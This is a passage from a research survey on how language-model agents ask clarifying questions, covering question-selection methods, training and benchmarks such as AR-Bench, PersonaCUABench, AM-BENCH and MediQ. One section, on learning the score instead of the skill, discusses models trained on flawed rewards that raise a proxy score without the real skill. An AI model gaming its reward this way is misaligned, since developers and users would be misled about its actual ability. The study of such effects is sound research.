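When each question loses points, it can be right to answer before being certain. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and two candidates remain, equally likely. A question that identifies the correct one raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1 before the deduction, so it's worth asking if the deduction is below 0.5. If one candidate is already 90 per cent likely, the same question adds only 0.1. With a deduction of 0.2, a sensible model would ask in the first case and answer straight away in the second. Final sufficiency is a fair measure of stopping only when questions don't lose points, because it would count that second decision as a failure even though asking would have lowered the expected score.

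The value of a question also depends on which agent asks it. If two agents get the same reply but only one acts on it, the question is useful only to that agent. *CLEAT* therefore measures value by experiment. During training, the researchers have an agent finish a task several times from the same point in a conversation after asking a particular question. They also have it finish several times from that point as it normally would, which may include asking other questions. The value of adding the question for that agent is the difference between the two average scores.

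A small extra network learns to predict these differences. When the agent is in use, it asks the question with the highest predicted value, but only if that value is above zero. The comparison runs to the end of the task, so unlike the Battleship rule, it can count the first question in the lamp problem as useful, as long as the agent goes on to ask the second.

In τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service test τ-bench, turns are limited, so each question leaves the agent one fewer for the task. *CLEAT* tested using information gain instead of predicted value to choose which questions the agent practised during training. Compared with training that used neither, this lowered the agent's success rate by 3.34 percentage points on the airline tasks and 2.00 on the telecom tasks. The researchers suggest that informative questions may have left too few turns for the work itself. But the results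 varied by about two to three points between runs, and there were only three runs, so the drops could be due to chance.

When a benchmark sets no penalty for asking a question, *CLEAT* uses zero. The agent then asks whenever it expects any benefit, which ignores the user's time. Users might prefer a higher threshold, and in medicine the tests that answer a doctor's questions also cost money.

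## What raises the scores and what does not

If a model does badly on these tests because it lacks a particular skill, giving it that skill should raise its score. Attempts to improve models' questioning are therefore also evidence about what the tests measure.

### The first attempts on AR-Bench

In 2025 Zhou and colleagues tried several methods on two Llama models that newer ones have since replaced. Some only added worked examples or detailed human-written instructions to the prompt. Tree search had the model propose three questions each round and used a checking rule to choose which one to keep. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate questions that had raised the process score, and preference training taught it to favour those questions over ones that hadn't. They also tested two methods designed for question-asking, but only on the smaller model. Proactive CoT sets out a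 questioning strategy in the prompt, and Uncertainty of Thoughts simulates replies to estimate how much each question would reveal.

| Method | 8B: murderer named | 8B: number found | 70B: murderer named | 70B: number found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 31% | 0% | 40% | 8% |
| Worked examples | 32% | 0% | 61% | 9% |
| Examples and instructions | 27% | 0% | 55% | 10% |
| Tree search | 45% | 2% | 40% | 14% |
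| Supervised fine-tuning | 62% | 0% | 59% | 0% |
| Preference training | 39% | 1% | 53% | 6% |
| Proactive CoT | 31% | 0% | | |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 10% | 1% | | |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that these methods offer little or no benefit. That fits the number game, but the detective results are more mixed. Worked examples alone raised the larger model's score by 21 points. Fine-tuning raised both models' scores, although the smaller model found out less than before. The larger model improved on both measures, answering 48.2 per cent of the key questions after fine-tuning and 51.4 per cent after preference training, up from 43.0 per cent.

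Some of the smaller differences may be noise. When the researchers changed only the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, the 8B model's detective score varied between 31 and 39 per cent. The baseline of 31 was the lowest of the five results, so preference training may not have helped that model.

Zhou and colleagues blame the failure of tree search on poor candidate questions and unreliable checking. A search can only choose among the questions the model proposes. For situation puzzles, the checking rule preferred questions that received a "yes". This is a bad rule because a question certain to get a yes reveals nothing. With this rule, the 8B model answered 24.0 per cent of the key questions, down from 28.6 per cent without search.

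The rule for the number game ranked guesses with more correct digits higher. It raised the 70B model's closeness score from 44.8 to 63.5 per cent, but the model found only 14 per cent of the numbers. Both rules depend on the replies, so the search seems to have used three replies for every one an ordinary player gets, and it still gained little.

### Choosing a question by calculation

A better checking rule would estimate how much each question is likely to reveal before anyone answers it. Bayesian question selection does this in five steps:

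1. Keep a set of hypotheses about the hidden target, each with a probability.
2. Have a language model propose several questions.
3. Predict the reply to each question under each hypothesis.
4. Calculate each question's expected information gain and ask the one with the highest.
5. Raise the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the actual reply, lower the others, and start again.

Suppose the shark, dolphin, penguin and turtle are equally likely and one reply in ten is wrong. The model proposes "Does it have feathers?" and "Is it warm-blooded?" The first separates the penguin from the other three and gains 0.41 bits of information on average. The second splits the animals into two pairs and gains 0.53, so the program asks that one. If the reply is yes, the probabilities of the dolphin and the penguin rise to 45 per cent each, and those of the shark and the turtle fall to 5 per cent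 each.

In Battleship, Grand and colleagues used sampled boards as the hypotheses, and the program chose among up to ten questions. The program also chose the shots, firing at the square most likely to contain a ship, and in the full method it decided when to ask. The table gives the targeting score, which runs from 0 to 1.

| | Llama-4-Scout | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.367 | 0.450 | 0.716 |
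| Program chooses the question | 0.393 | 0.471 | 0.698 |
| Program chooses the shot | 0.685 | 0.727 | 0.708 |
| Program chooses both | 0.741 | 0.753 | 0.722 |
| Program also decides when to ask | 0.764 | 0.782 | not run |

With the full method, Llama-4-Scout beat human players in 82 per cent of simulated match-ups and GPT-5 in 67 per cent, at about a hundredth of GPT-5's cost. But a program that never asks questions and always fires at the square most likely to be a hit scores 0.614, about the same as people (0.615). Replacing Llama-4-Scout with that program would therefore achieve about three-fifths of the full method's improvement. The remaining 0.15 is a better estimate of what the questions contributed than the whole improvement is.

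The table also helps explain why better questions alone raised the score so little. They raised Llama-4-Scout's score by 0.026 when the model chose its own shots and by 0.056 when the program chose them, because the program made fuller use of the replies.

GPT-5 gained almost nothing from better questions or shots. Its own questions were already close to the maximum, and Grand and colleagues suggest that it may already use effective strategies. They didn't run the full method on it because of the cost.

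Better questions mattered more when the researchers repeated the experiment with the board game Guess Who. The player had eight questions to identify one of 100 characters, and a single guess at the end. Even a perfect player would need seven questions to guarantee success, so few could be wasted. Over 60 games, better questions alone raised Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 30 to 45 per cent and GPT-4o's from 62 to 73 per cent. When the program also made the final guess, the rates rose to 72 and 90 per cent.

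### When the model has to supply the hypotheses

The calculation is easy in both games because the rules or a list of characters determine the hypotheses. In BED-LLM, a 2025 method by Choudhury and colleagues, the language model supplies the hypotheses by naming possible targets. The method discards those that conflict with earlier replies, and the model then predicts the answer to each proposed question for each remaining target.

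Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, tested their own version of BED-LLM on Twenty Questions. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method raised the success rate from 7.6 to 19.2 per cent on animals and from 6.8 to 22.8 per cent on plants. With a 14-billion-parameter model, it raised success on plants from 11.8 to 21.0 per cent but reduced it on animals from 35.0 to 26.4 per cent. Each game also took 25 to 36 times as long.

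In a second reimplementation, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* reports that BED-LLM sometimes did worse than the unaided model, and suggests that the model's own estimates of the possible targets and replies limit the method. For example, if the model lists only mammals as possible targets, the method will treat asking whether the animal has six legs as worthless, even when the target is a honey bee. Both reimplementations used small models, so the method may do better with stronger ones.

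BALAR, by Echarghaoui and colleagues, has the language model break the problem into a few unknown factors before the conversation starts, rather than list complete answers. For a patient with headaches, one factor is the trigger pattern, which may be acute, chronic or episodic. The model labels each value "likely", "neutral" or "unlikely", writes some questions, and uses the same labels to predict the replies. Ordinary code turns the labels into probabilities, picks the most informative question and updates the probabilities after each reply. If the remaining questions can't reduce the uncertainty enough in the turns left, the model adds another factor and writes new questions about it.

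With Qwen2.5-32B, BALAR beat the best competing method by a relative 14.6 per cent on AR-Bench's detective cases and 38.5 per cent on its situation puzzles. Echarghaoui and colleagues scored the puzzles by meaning instead of shared characters. On iCraft-MD, a set of 140 patient cases, BALAR reached 73.6 per cent, compared with about 56 per cent for the best competitor and 83.6 per cent for a model given the full record.

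These are BALAR's best results from several settings, which the researchers chose using the same cases as the final score. When they chose the settings on half the cases and tested them on the other half, BALAR still beat the strongest competitor in four of six comparisons, even though the competitors kept their best settings. BALAR also needs a reasonably capable model. On the situation puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B did worse with BALAR than with a competing method.

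Another experiment on the patient cases compared three ways of choosing the next question. Choosing by information gain gave 67.9 per cent accuracy, letting the language model choose gave 61.4, and choosing at random gave 52.1. Each figure has a standard error of about four points, so information gain's advantage over the model's own choice could be chance, but its advantage over random choice is less likely to be. When the researchers stopped BALAR from adding factors during the conversation, accuracy fell to 58.6 per cent.

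### Training the skill into the model

This calculation takes time on every turn. Training can move the work to an earlier stage by rewarding a model for informative questions until it asks them without the calculation. Researchers call this amortisation.

Hartmann and colleagues trained the two Qwen models on Twenty Questions with 1,000 targets in 20 categories, then tested them on two new categories, animals and plants. The 7B model's success rate rose from 7.6 to 21.0 per cent on animals and from 6.8 to 16.6 per cent on plants. The 14B model gained only 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants. The trained models played as fast as the untrained ones.

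In one game chosen as an illustration, the target was a honey bee. The untrained 14B model never asked whether the animal was a mammal. From its seventh question on, it asked about deer, pigs, sheep, rodents, horses and other mammals until it ran out of turns. The trained model first asked whether the animal was a mammal, and it found the bee with its eleventh question.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from rewarding informative questions. Hartmann and colleagues rewarded only correct guesses for the first half of training, because the models rarely guessed at all, and added the reward for information gain later. When Kriz and colleagues trained a different model with only the information reward, it did no better than the untrained model unless it wrote out its reasoning before each question.

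The benefit nearly disappeared on MediQ's medical cases, where the 7B model's accuracy rose from 46.7 to 47.6 per cent and the 14B model's from 54.1 to 54.2 per cent.

Kriz and colleagues instead trained the reasoning that a small model, Gemma-4-E4B, writes before each question. They calculated the reward from a fixed list of 200 animals and used GPT-5 to predict the replies, so a small model's poor estimates couldn't distort the reward. The trained model won 43.3 per cent of its games on animals it hadn't played during training, and it also beat the untrained model on plants, celebrities and countries. The results on those other categories are better evidence of a general skill, because the test animals were among the 200 used to calculate the reward. Reasoning without the training lowered the success rate in every category, whereas it helped in Guess My City.

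A separate model for MediQ, trained on guessing games about diseases, asked five questions about each patient. GPT-5 then read the conversation and chose the diagnosis. Accuracy rose from 90.5 to 94.7 per cent on 95 skin cases with diagnoses not in the training lists, and from 84.8 to 90.2 per cent on 92 cases from other specialties. That is four more correct cases in the first group and five in the second. Because GPT-5 chose the diagnosis throughout, the improvement must have come from the questions or from chance.

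Echarghaoui and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate BALAR in an experiment with Llama asking and Qwen answering, where accuracy had more room to improve. On patients not used in training, it rose from 67.5 per cent to 72.9 after supervised fine-tuning, 74.8 after preference training and 75.6 after reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for questions that reduce uncertainty. Before training, Llama typically repeated the same two or three questions over 25 turns. Afterwards it asked five to seven different ones, so some of the improvement may have come simply from less repetition.

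Training can also teach a model to ask a question that becomes useful only later, like the first question about the two-switch lamp. Kriz and colleagues built a diagnosis task in which one test reveals nothing about the disease but shows which other tests are worth doing. They trained one model on the information from the next test alone and another on the information from the next two. Only the second learned to start with that test. After five tests, the second model's results identified the disease in 75.0 per cent of cases, compared with 30.2 per cent for the first model's. In ordinary Twenty Questions, rewarding the model for later replies added at most about 0.02 bits per question, perhaps because useful questions there usually reveal something immediately.

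### Whether the ability was there already

When outside help raises a weak model's score, the model may have lacked the ability or had it and not used it. In Battleship, Llama-4-Scout's average information gain rose from 0.242 bits to 0.469 when a program picked the best of several questions it had produced. GPT-5 gained almost the same amount without help, so Llama-4-Scout could produce questions as informative as GPT-5's but didn't pick them out. Its shooting also improved, but that isn't evidence of a hidden ability, because the program that chose the shots doesn't need a language model.

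BALAR's results also suggest that language models have knowledge they don't normally use, because the model provides every factor, question and prediction, and the code only does the arithmetic. However, BALAR calls the model many more times than an ordinary conversation does, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation. Similarly, Hartmann and colleagues' 7B model improved at identifying plants after practising on other categories, while its scores on three general tests barely changed. It probably already knew the relevant facts about plants and learned to use them better.

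Choosing among candidate questions can't help when none of them is good. This may be why tree search helped so little in AR-Bench. Similarly, a weaker model in *Re-Search* gained more from other models' questions than from extra questions of its own. A low score reflects how a model asks questions unaided, but a system built around the same model might do much better, provided that the model can produce some good questions and something else can recognise them.

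### Learning the score instead of the skill

Training on a score can raise that score without improving what it was meant to measure. In AR-Bench's number game, for example, preference training raised Llama-3.1-8B's closeness score but barely changed its success rate.

Kriz and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a deliberately flawed reward. They replaced a varied list of 100 animals with 100 mammals, and used only mammals in the training games. "Is it a mammal?" then received almost no reward, although it is a good opening question when the target could be any animal. On a mixed set of animals, the resulting model won 16.7 per cent of its games, compared with 41.3 per cent for the model trained on the varied list. It did worse than the untrained model on animals that weren't mammals, and worse than the model trained on the varied list even on mammals.

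AskBench's training reward closely resembles its test score. Zhao and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen model on other problems with the same kind of checklist. Before the final turn, the model earns 0.8 for a question that covers at least one checklist item and 1.0 for one that covers them all. It loses 0.8 for a question that covers none and 2 for answering early. On the final turn, it earns 1 for a correct answer, loses 1 for a wrong one, and loses 2 for asking another question. Zhao and colleagues report that the training improved both accuracy and checklist coverage, including in subjects outside the training data.

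Rewarding coverage is expected to raise it, so the gain in accuracy is more informative. The reward also penalises any answer before the last turn, even if the user has already supplied everything, so a model could learn to keep asking questions. AskBench's count of unnecessary questions can help detect this, and the researchers also use the complete requests in IN3 to measure how often a model answers directly.

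A convincing held-out test would use targets that appear neither in the training games nor in the list used for the reward. It would also measure something that wasn't rewarded, such as the accuracy of a separate model that reads the conversation, and include some problems with nothing missing. None of these experiments does all three. Kriz and colleagues' medical test uses a separate model to read the conversation, but they took the diseases for their training games from MediQ's own answer options. Hartmann and colleagues ran a stricter test of a general skill, because they gave their models no medical training before testing them on MediQ. Accuracy rose by less than one percentage point.

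## What the scores say about agents doing real tasks

Practice at guessing games barely helped Hartmann and colleagues' models with medical cases. If the skill carries over so poorly from one question-and-answer task to another, a low score in a game may be a poor guide to how a model would do as an agent handling someone's shopping or a company's files. The rules of Twenty Questions tell the model to ask questions, but an agent given a request has to notice for itself that information is missing, and it usually has other ways to find things out.

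### Web tasks for users who leave things out

In *PersonaCUABench*, simulated users describe web tasks to an agent in their own words. Li and colleagues ran each of nine models five times on every task, once with the original instruction and once with each of four simulated users, making 3,330 runs in total. A task's score is the share of its requirements that the agent met. The average score was 0.689 with the original instructions and 0.441 with the simulated users' requests, and each model's score fell by 28 to 45 per cent.

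The obvious explanation is that the agents didn't ask for what the users had left out. Only 24 per cent of their questions were about a requirement the user had omitted, while 53 per cent were about something the user had already stated and the rest had nothing to do with the requirements. The table shows how often each model asked at least one question when working for a simulated user.

| Model | Asked on information tasks | Asked on action tasks | Score with original instructions | Share of score lost with simulated users |
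|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 53.5% | 0.675 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 49.3% | 0.678 | 31% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 40.3% | 0.686 | 45% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0% | 31.2% | 0.696 | 37% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.3% | 27.1% | 0.729 | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.6% | 22.9% | 0.768 | 37% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.3% | 16.7% | 0.548 | 35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 6.4% | 0.734 | 42% |
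| Grok 4.6 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 0.684 | 28% |

Models that asked questions more often didn't reliably lose less of their score. Grok 4.6 hardly ever asked and lost the smallest share, while Gemini 3.8 Flash asked almost as rarely and lost 42 per cent. GPT-6 Astra asked the most and lost about as much as the average model. Only 15 per cent of its questions were about an omitted requirement.

Some of the questions about things the user had already stated were sensible. On action tasks, agents asked at least one question in 78 per cent of runs where the user wanted to review the work first, mostly to confirm a step, and in 16 per cent of runs where the user just wanted the agent to act. A score based on information gain would undervalue a question like "Shall I send this offer for $1,800?", because the agent learns almost nothing if it already expects a yes, but asking can prevent an expensive mistake.

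When Li and colleagues made GPT-6 Astra ask a question before acting on the simulated users' requests, the share of runs with a question rose from 38 to 100 per cent, but the score fell from 0.434 to 0.421, a change small enough to be due to chance. Overall, the extra questions didn't uncover more of the users' requirements. On information tasks, users had mentioned 75.7 per cent of the requirements by the end of the conversation when asking was optional and 74.0 per cent when it was required. Giving the model a description of the user didn't recover the loss either.

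GPT-6 Astra could ask, then, but mostly asked about the wrong things, which is the kind of weakness that a questioning game is meant to detect. Poor questions explain only part of the fall, though. Li and colleagues looked for the main cause in each of the 1,230 runs that scored lower than the same model had with the original instruction:

- In 59.9 per cent, the agent acted on the requirements the user had mentioned and still got at least one wrong.
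- In 17.1 per cent, it failed only on requirements the user never mentioned.
- In 2.1 per cent, it ignored a requirement the user had mentioned.
- The remaining 20.9 per cent ended before the final step. In more than half of these, the user had asked for a draft or a chance to review, so the agent did as the user wished and failed the check anyway.

Missing information played a larger part on the information tasks, where 46 per cent of the lower-scoring runs missed at least one requirement that the user hadn't mentioned, often along with other requirements. The split between mentioned and unmentioned requirements is also uncertain, because a language model made it. Two people checked a sample of its judgements, and one agreed with it only slightly more often than chance would predict.

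Agents often failed to meet an omitted requirement even after asking about it. They met it in 14 of 20 cases on action tasks, but in only 10 of 33 on information tasks. With the original instructions, agents met the same information requirements 61 per cent of the time.

### Missing goals, context and limits

The effect of a gap depends on what kind of information is missing. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the MT-InfoSeek team) has seven versions of each of 48 office and computing tasks. One version is complete. In each of the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing.

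One task is to count the lines in a file. The version with a missing goal names the file but doesn't say what to do with it. In a sales report task, the version with missing context doesn't say which source to trust or how to submit the result. In a meeting-scheduling task, the version with missing constraints leaves out a ban on opening protected material.

Five models tried every version three times with each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total. A harness is the software that assembles what the model reads and carries out its actions. A run succeeds if the agent finishes the intended work and keeps to the intended limits. The complete version of the task defines both, so a run can fail for breaking a limit the agent never saw.

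| Version | Finished the work | Kept to the limits | Succeeded | Asked a question | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | | |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
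| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

When the goal was unclear, agents usually failed to finish the task but seldom did anything forbidden. When they lacked clear context, they searched for it, using about 66,600 more tokens per run than with complete instructions, and still finished far less often. When the instructions left out the constraints, agents finished as often as with complete instructions but nearly always violated those constraints, and they asked a question in only about one run in twenty.

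Agents probably asked most about missing goals because those gaps are the easiest to notice. A file with no instruction obviously needs one, but a request can still look complete after a rule is removed.

The zero success rate for missing constraints is too harsh. In the scheduling task, the version without the ban on opening protected files also tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opens those files is following the instructions it has, and a person given the same message might well open them too.

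Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. Huang, Li and colleagues instead estimated what answers would have been worth. If an agent asked anything, they replaced the result of that run with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. If it didn't ask, they kept its own result. This gives

estimated gain = share of runs with a question × average improvement in those runs

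When the goal was missing, agents asked in 31.8 per cent of runs, and the replacement raised success in those runs by 75.5 percentage points. Averaged over all runs with a missing goal, the estimated gain is about 24 points (0.318 × 75.5). When constraints were missing, the replacement raised success by 64.8 points, but agents asked in only 4.9 per cent of runs, so the estimated average gain is about 3 points.

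This method avoids the errors of simulated users, but it favors the agent because it assumes that any question, however poor, brings back everything the agent lacked, and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start. It also doesn't count any rules the agent broke before asking. GPT-6 Astra gained nothing in *PersonaCUABench* when it had to ask and got actual replies. The *AM-BENCH* estimates are therefore more useful for measuring how often agents ask when a perfect answer would help, but they can't show whether the agents choose good questions.

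### Research agents that answer a different question

Deep-research agents search for sources and write long reports with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the request is incomplete. To find out what people leave out, they had three junior researchers use one of these agents for two weeks and rephrase any request that led to an unsatisfactory report. In 176 of 203 cases, the final request contained information missing from the first. The first request lacked a limit on its scope in 45 per cent of these cases, a precise technical term in 37 per cent, and a preference about the answer in 33 per cent.

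The team then removed the same kinds of detail from the requests in three existing tests and scored the reports against the complete requests. The table gives the results for ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions, with all three kinds of detail removed. The last three columns show how the agents reacted to the incomplete requests.

| Agent | Score, complete request | Score, details removed | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
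|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi-DR | 0.840 | 0.334 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.791 | 0.294 | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.610 | 0.215 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |

On the other two tests, the agents lost between 26 and 53 per cent of their scores. Readers would get little warning of this from the citations, because the sources supported the agents' claims about as often as before. One complete request was about using an inhaled drug to control bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding from the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

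Agents that stated an assumption usually lost more than agents that noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents noticed mainly the more serious gaps, so the larger loss doesn't show that stating an assumption makes a report worse.

The awareness scores are a harsh measure of the agents. How well a drug controls bleeding in general is a reasonable question, and an agent that answers it broadly hasn't missed anything in the wording. Only the researchers know that the user wanted something narrower, so the agent would have to suspect a gap that the request doesn't show, as with the missing rules in *AM-BENCH*.

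### Programs that do the asking

A model can also write a program to ask the questions for it. *InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collects 322 programming-contest problems that call for such a program. In one example, the judge holds a hidden list of zeros and ones, and the program has to find the third zero within a limited number of queries. Each query can ask for the sum of any stretch of the list. The model writes the program without seeing any replies, so it has to plan how to respond to every possible one.

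The two best models, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview and GPT-5.2, solved 55 and 54 per cent of the problems on the first attempt. Both date from 2025, and newer models have replaced them. On 150 of the problems, the researchers also tried giving the program all the hidden data at the start:

| Model | Solved when it had to query | Solved with the data revealed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51.1% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 31.3% | 56.0% |
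| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, with reasoning | 5.6% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, without reasoning | 1.1% | 18.0% |

Every model did better with the data revealed, and the two versions of Qwen3-14B swapped ranks. A model's rank on complete problems therefore does not always predict its rank on problems with hidden information.

The difference between the columns reflects more than how badly a model asks, because revealing the data can also remove most of the problem. Finding the third zero in a list, for example, is trivial once the list is visible. The breakdown of failures doesn't separate poor questions from other errors either. GPT-5.2's programs ran out of queries in 10 per cent of their failures and broke the rules for exchanging messages in 16 per cent. In 61 per cent, they followed the rules but gave a wrong answer, which could come from planning the queries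 badly or misusing the replies.

An agent might need to plan all its queries in advance to write a script that searches a large database. But a model that is bad at this could still ask good questions in conversation, where it can read each reply before choosing the next question.

### Medical consultations

In *MediQ* (2024), a language model plays the doctor. It starts with the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and can ask for more information before it answers a multiple-choice question. For comparison, the researchers also gave models the full record, or only the question and its options. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 3 models, all long superseded.

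These models never asked for missing information unless their instructions included that option, and instead answered with what they had. Including the option didn't solve the problem. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), a later study of clinical models, notes that in *MediQ*, prompting models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses less accurate. This may be partly because models already scored high on these cases without asking questions, which left little for even a good question to add.

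Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, shows that AI can do much better when it is built to investigate. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that it correctly diagnosed up to 85 per cent of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A panel of 21 generalist doctors scored 19.9 per cent, but The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* notes that they worked without search engines, textbooks or colleagues.

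In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI made the comparison with doctors fairer by letting them use reference materials. The system and the doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The system was right in 83 per cent of very hard cases, compared with 36 per cent for the doctors. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

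These scores combine the choice of questions and tests with the final diagnosis, so they don't show how much of the system's lead came from asking better questions. The system's lower costs suggest that it didn't raise its accuracy simply by ordering every available test. OR Manager's *Microsoft AI outperforms doctors in diagnostic accuracy, cost efficiency* (2025) reports that the system reached 80 per cent accuracy while cutting diagnostic costs by 20 per cent, because it chose cheaper tests and procedures.

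*MediQ* and the Microsoft studies differ too much to compare directly. The models are years apart, and MAI-DxO is a system built around language models rather than a single model with a short instruction. But the Microsoft results show that language models can diagnose well even when they have to gather the evidence themselves, despite the poor results in *MediQ*.

### Long tasks and incomplete requests

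Agents can now do very long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers.

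A task with a checkable answer has a definite goal, which someone has usually written down. The models tested in *PersonaCUABench* lost about a third of their score when the goal came in a user's own words instead. An agent can therefore be good at long tasks but bad at handling gaps in a request. This means a low score for asking questions is no reason to doubt METR's time-horizon figures, and a long time horizon doesn't show that a model will notice when a request is missing information.

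None of these agent studies reports a correlation between its results and scores on a questioning game, and neither do AR-Bench, MT-InfoSeek or *Re-Search*. Without one, nobody can say how well a game score predicts an agent's performance. Too few models appear in both kinds of test to settle the question, and two of them go against the prediction that models with higher game scores do better as agents.

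GPT-5.4 was the best model at asking questions in *Re-Search*. But as a research agent, it asked the user no questions in more than 80 per cent of its runs, even with the most incomplete requests. It can evidently ask good questions when a game requires them, but it seldom starts asking on its own.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash did poorly in *Re-Search*, but in *AM-BENCH* a version of it had the highest average success rate of the five models on tasks with incomplete instructions, at 24.8 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol did best with complete instructions but came fourth with incomplete ones, at 17.0 per cent.

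Scores agree more closely when the tests are similar. Three open models were tested on both *InteractBench* and MT-InfoSeek's logic problems with three missing facts, though perhaps with different settings. They rank in the same order on both, with gpt-oss-120B first, gpt-oss-20B second and Qwen3-30B third. General ability could explain this as easily as a specific skill at asking questions.

To properly measure the link between game scores and agent performance, researchers could give a larger group of models both a questioning game and a set of agent tasks, and run each agent task with and without some of its facts. The difference between the two runs would show how much the missing facts reduce each model's performance. If the games measure something agents need, models with low game scores should show larger drops.

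### Other reasons for a low score

A model may fail to ask because its training never rewarded asking. Wen and colleagues note that developers typically train and evaluate research agents on complete requests, so these agents get little practice at noticing missing information. This failure still matters to users, but it is different from being unable to choose a good question, and an instruction or some training may be enough to fix it. The training in *CLEAT*, for instance, improved a small model's judgement of when to ask. But a habit of not asking can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra did no better when it had to ask.

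The software around a model, called a harness, also affects how often it asks. In *AM-BENCH*, agents asked in 26.6 per cent of incomplete runs with a harness called NullClaw, but in only 8.5 to 10.7 per cent with the other three. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3 per cent of its runs with NullClaw and 3.0 per cent with OpenClaw, so a test with only one of these harnesses would have made it seem to ask either often or almost never. GPT-5.6 Sol asked less with NullClaw (10.5 per cent) than with OpenClaw (19.4 per cent). When Huang, Li and colleagues left NullClaw out, asking rates varied more between models than between harnesses, so the model matters too.

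Some products don't let users answer an agent's question in the same conversation. The public version of DR Tulu that the junior researchers used doesn't support follow-up messages, so they had to submit each clarification as a new request.

Agents can also look for a missing fact instead of asking for it. In *AM-BENCH*'s sales report task, the version with missing context still includes a tool whose name refers to the "primary data", which strongly hints at the right source. An agent that follows this hint and checks the file avoids interrupting the user. Games like Twenty Questions don't offer this option, so they can't test whether a model chooses well between searching and asking.

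Finally, a model may do badly because it misunderstands an unfamiliar test format. In *InteractBench*, 40 per cent of gpt-oss-120B's failures came from programs that got stuck waiting. Li, Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may have mistaken these problems for ordinary ones, in which all the data arrives at the start.

For most models, though, unfamiliarity seems to explain little of the difficulty. When the researchers showed GPT-5.2 a solved example, the share of problems it solved within five attempts rose only from 70.5 to 71.4 per cent. Qwen3-14B's share rose from 12.1 to 14.3 per cent. In another experiment, the researchers showed GPT-5.2 its program's errors and let it revise the program over five rounds. The share of its failures that came from breaking the message rules fell from 14 to 4 per cent, but wrong answers still made up more than 60 per cent of the remaining failures.
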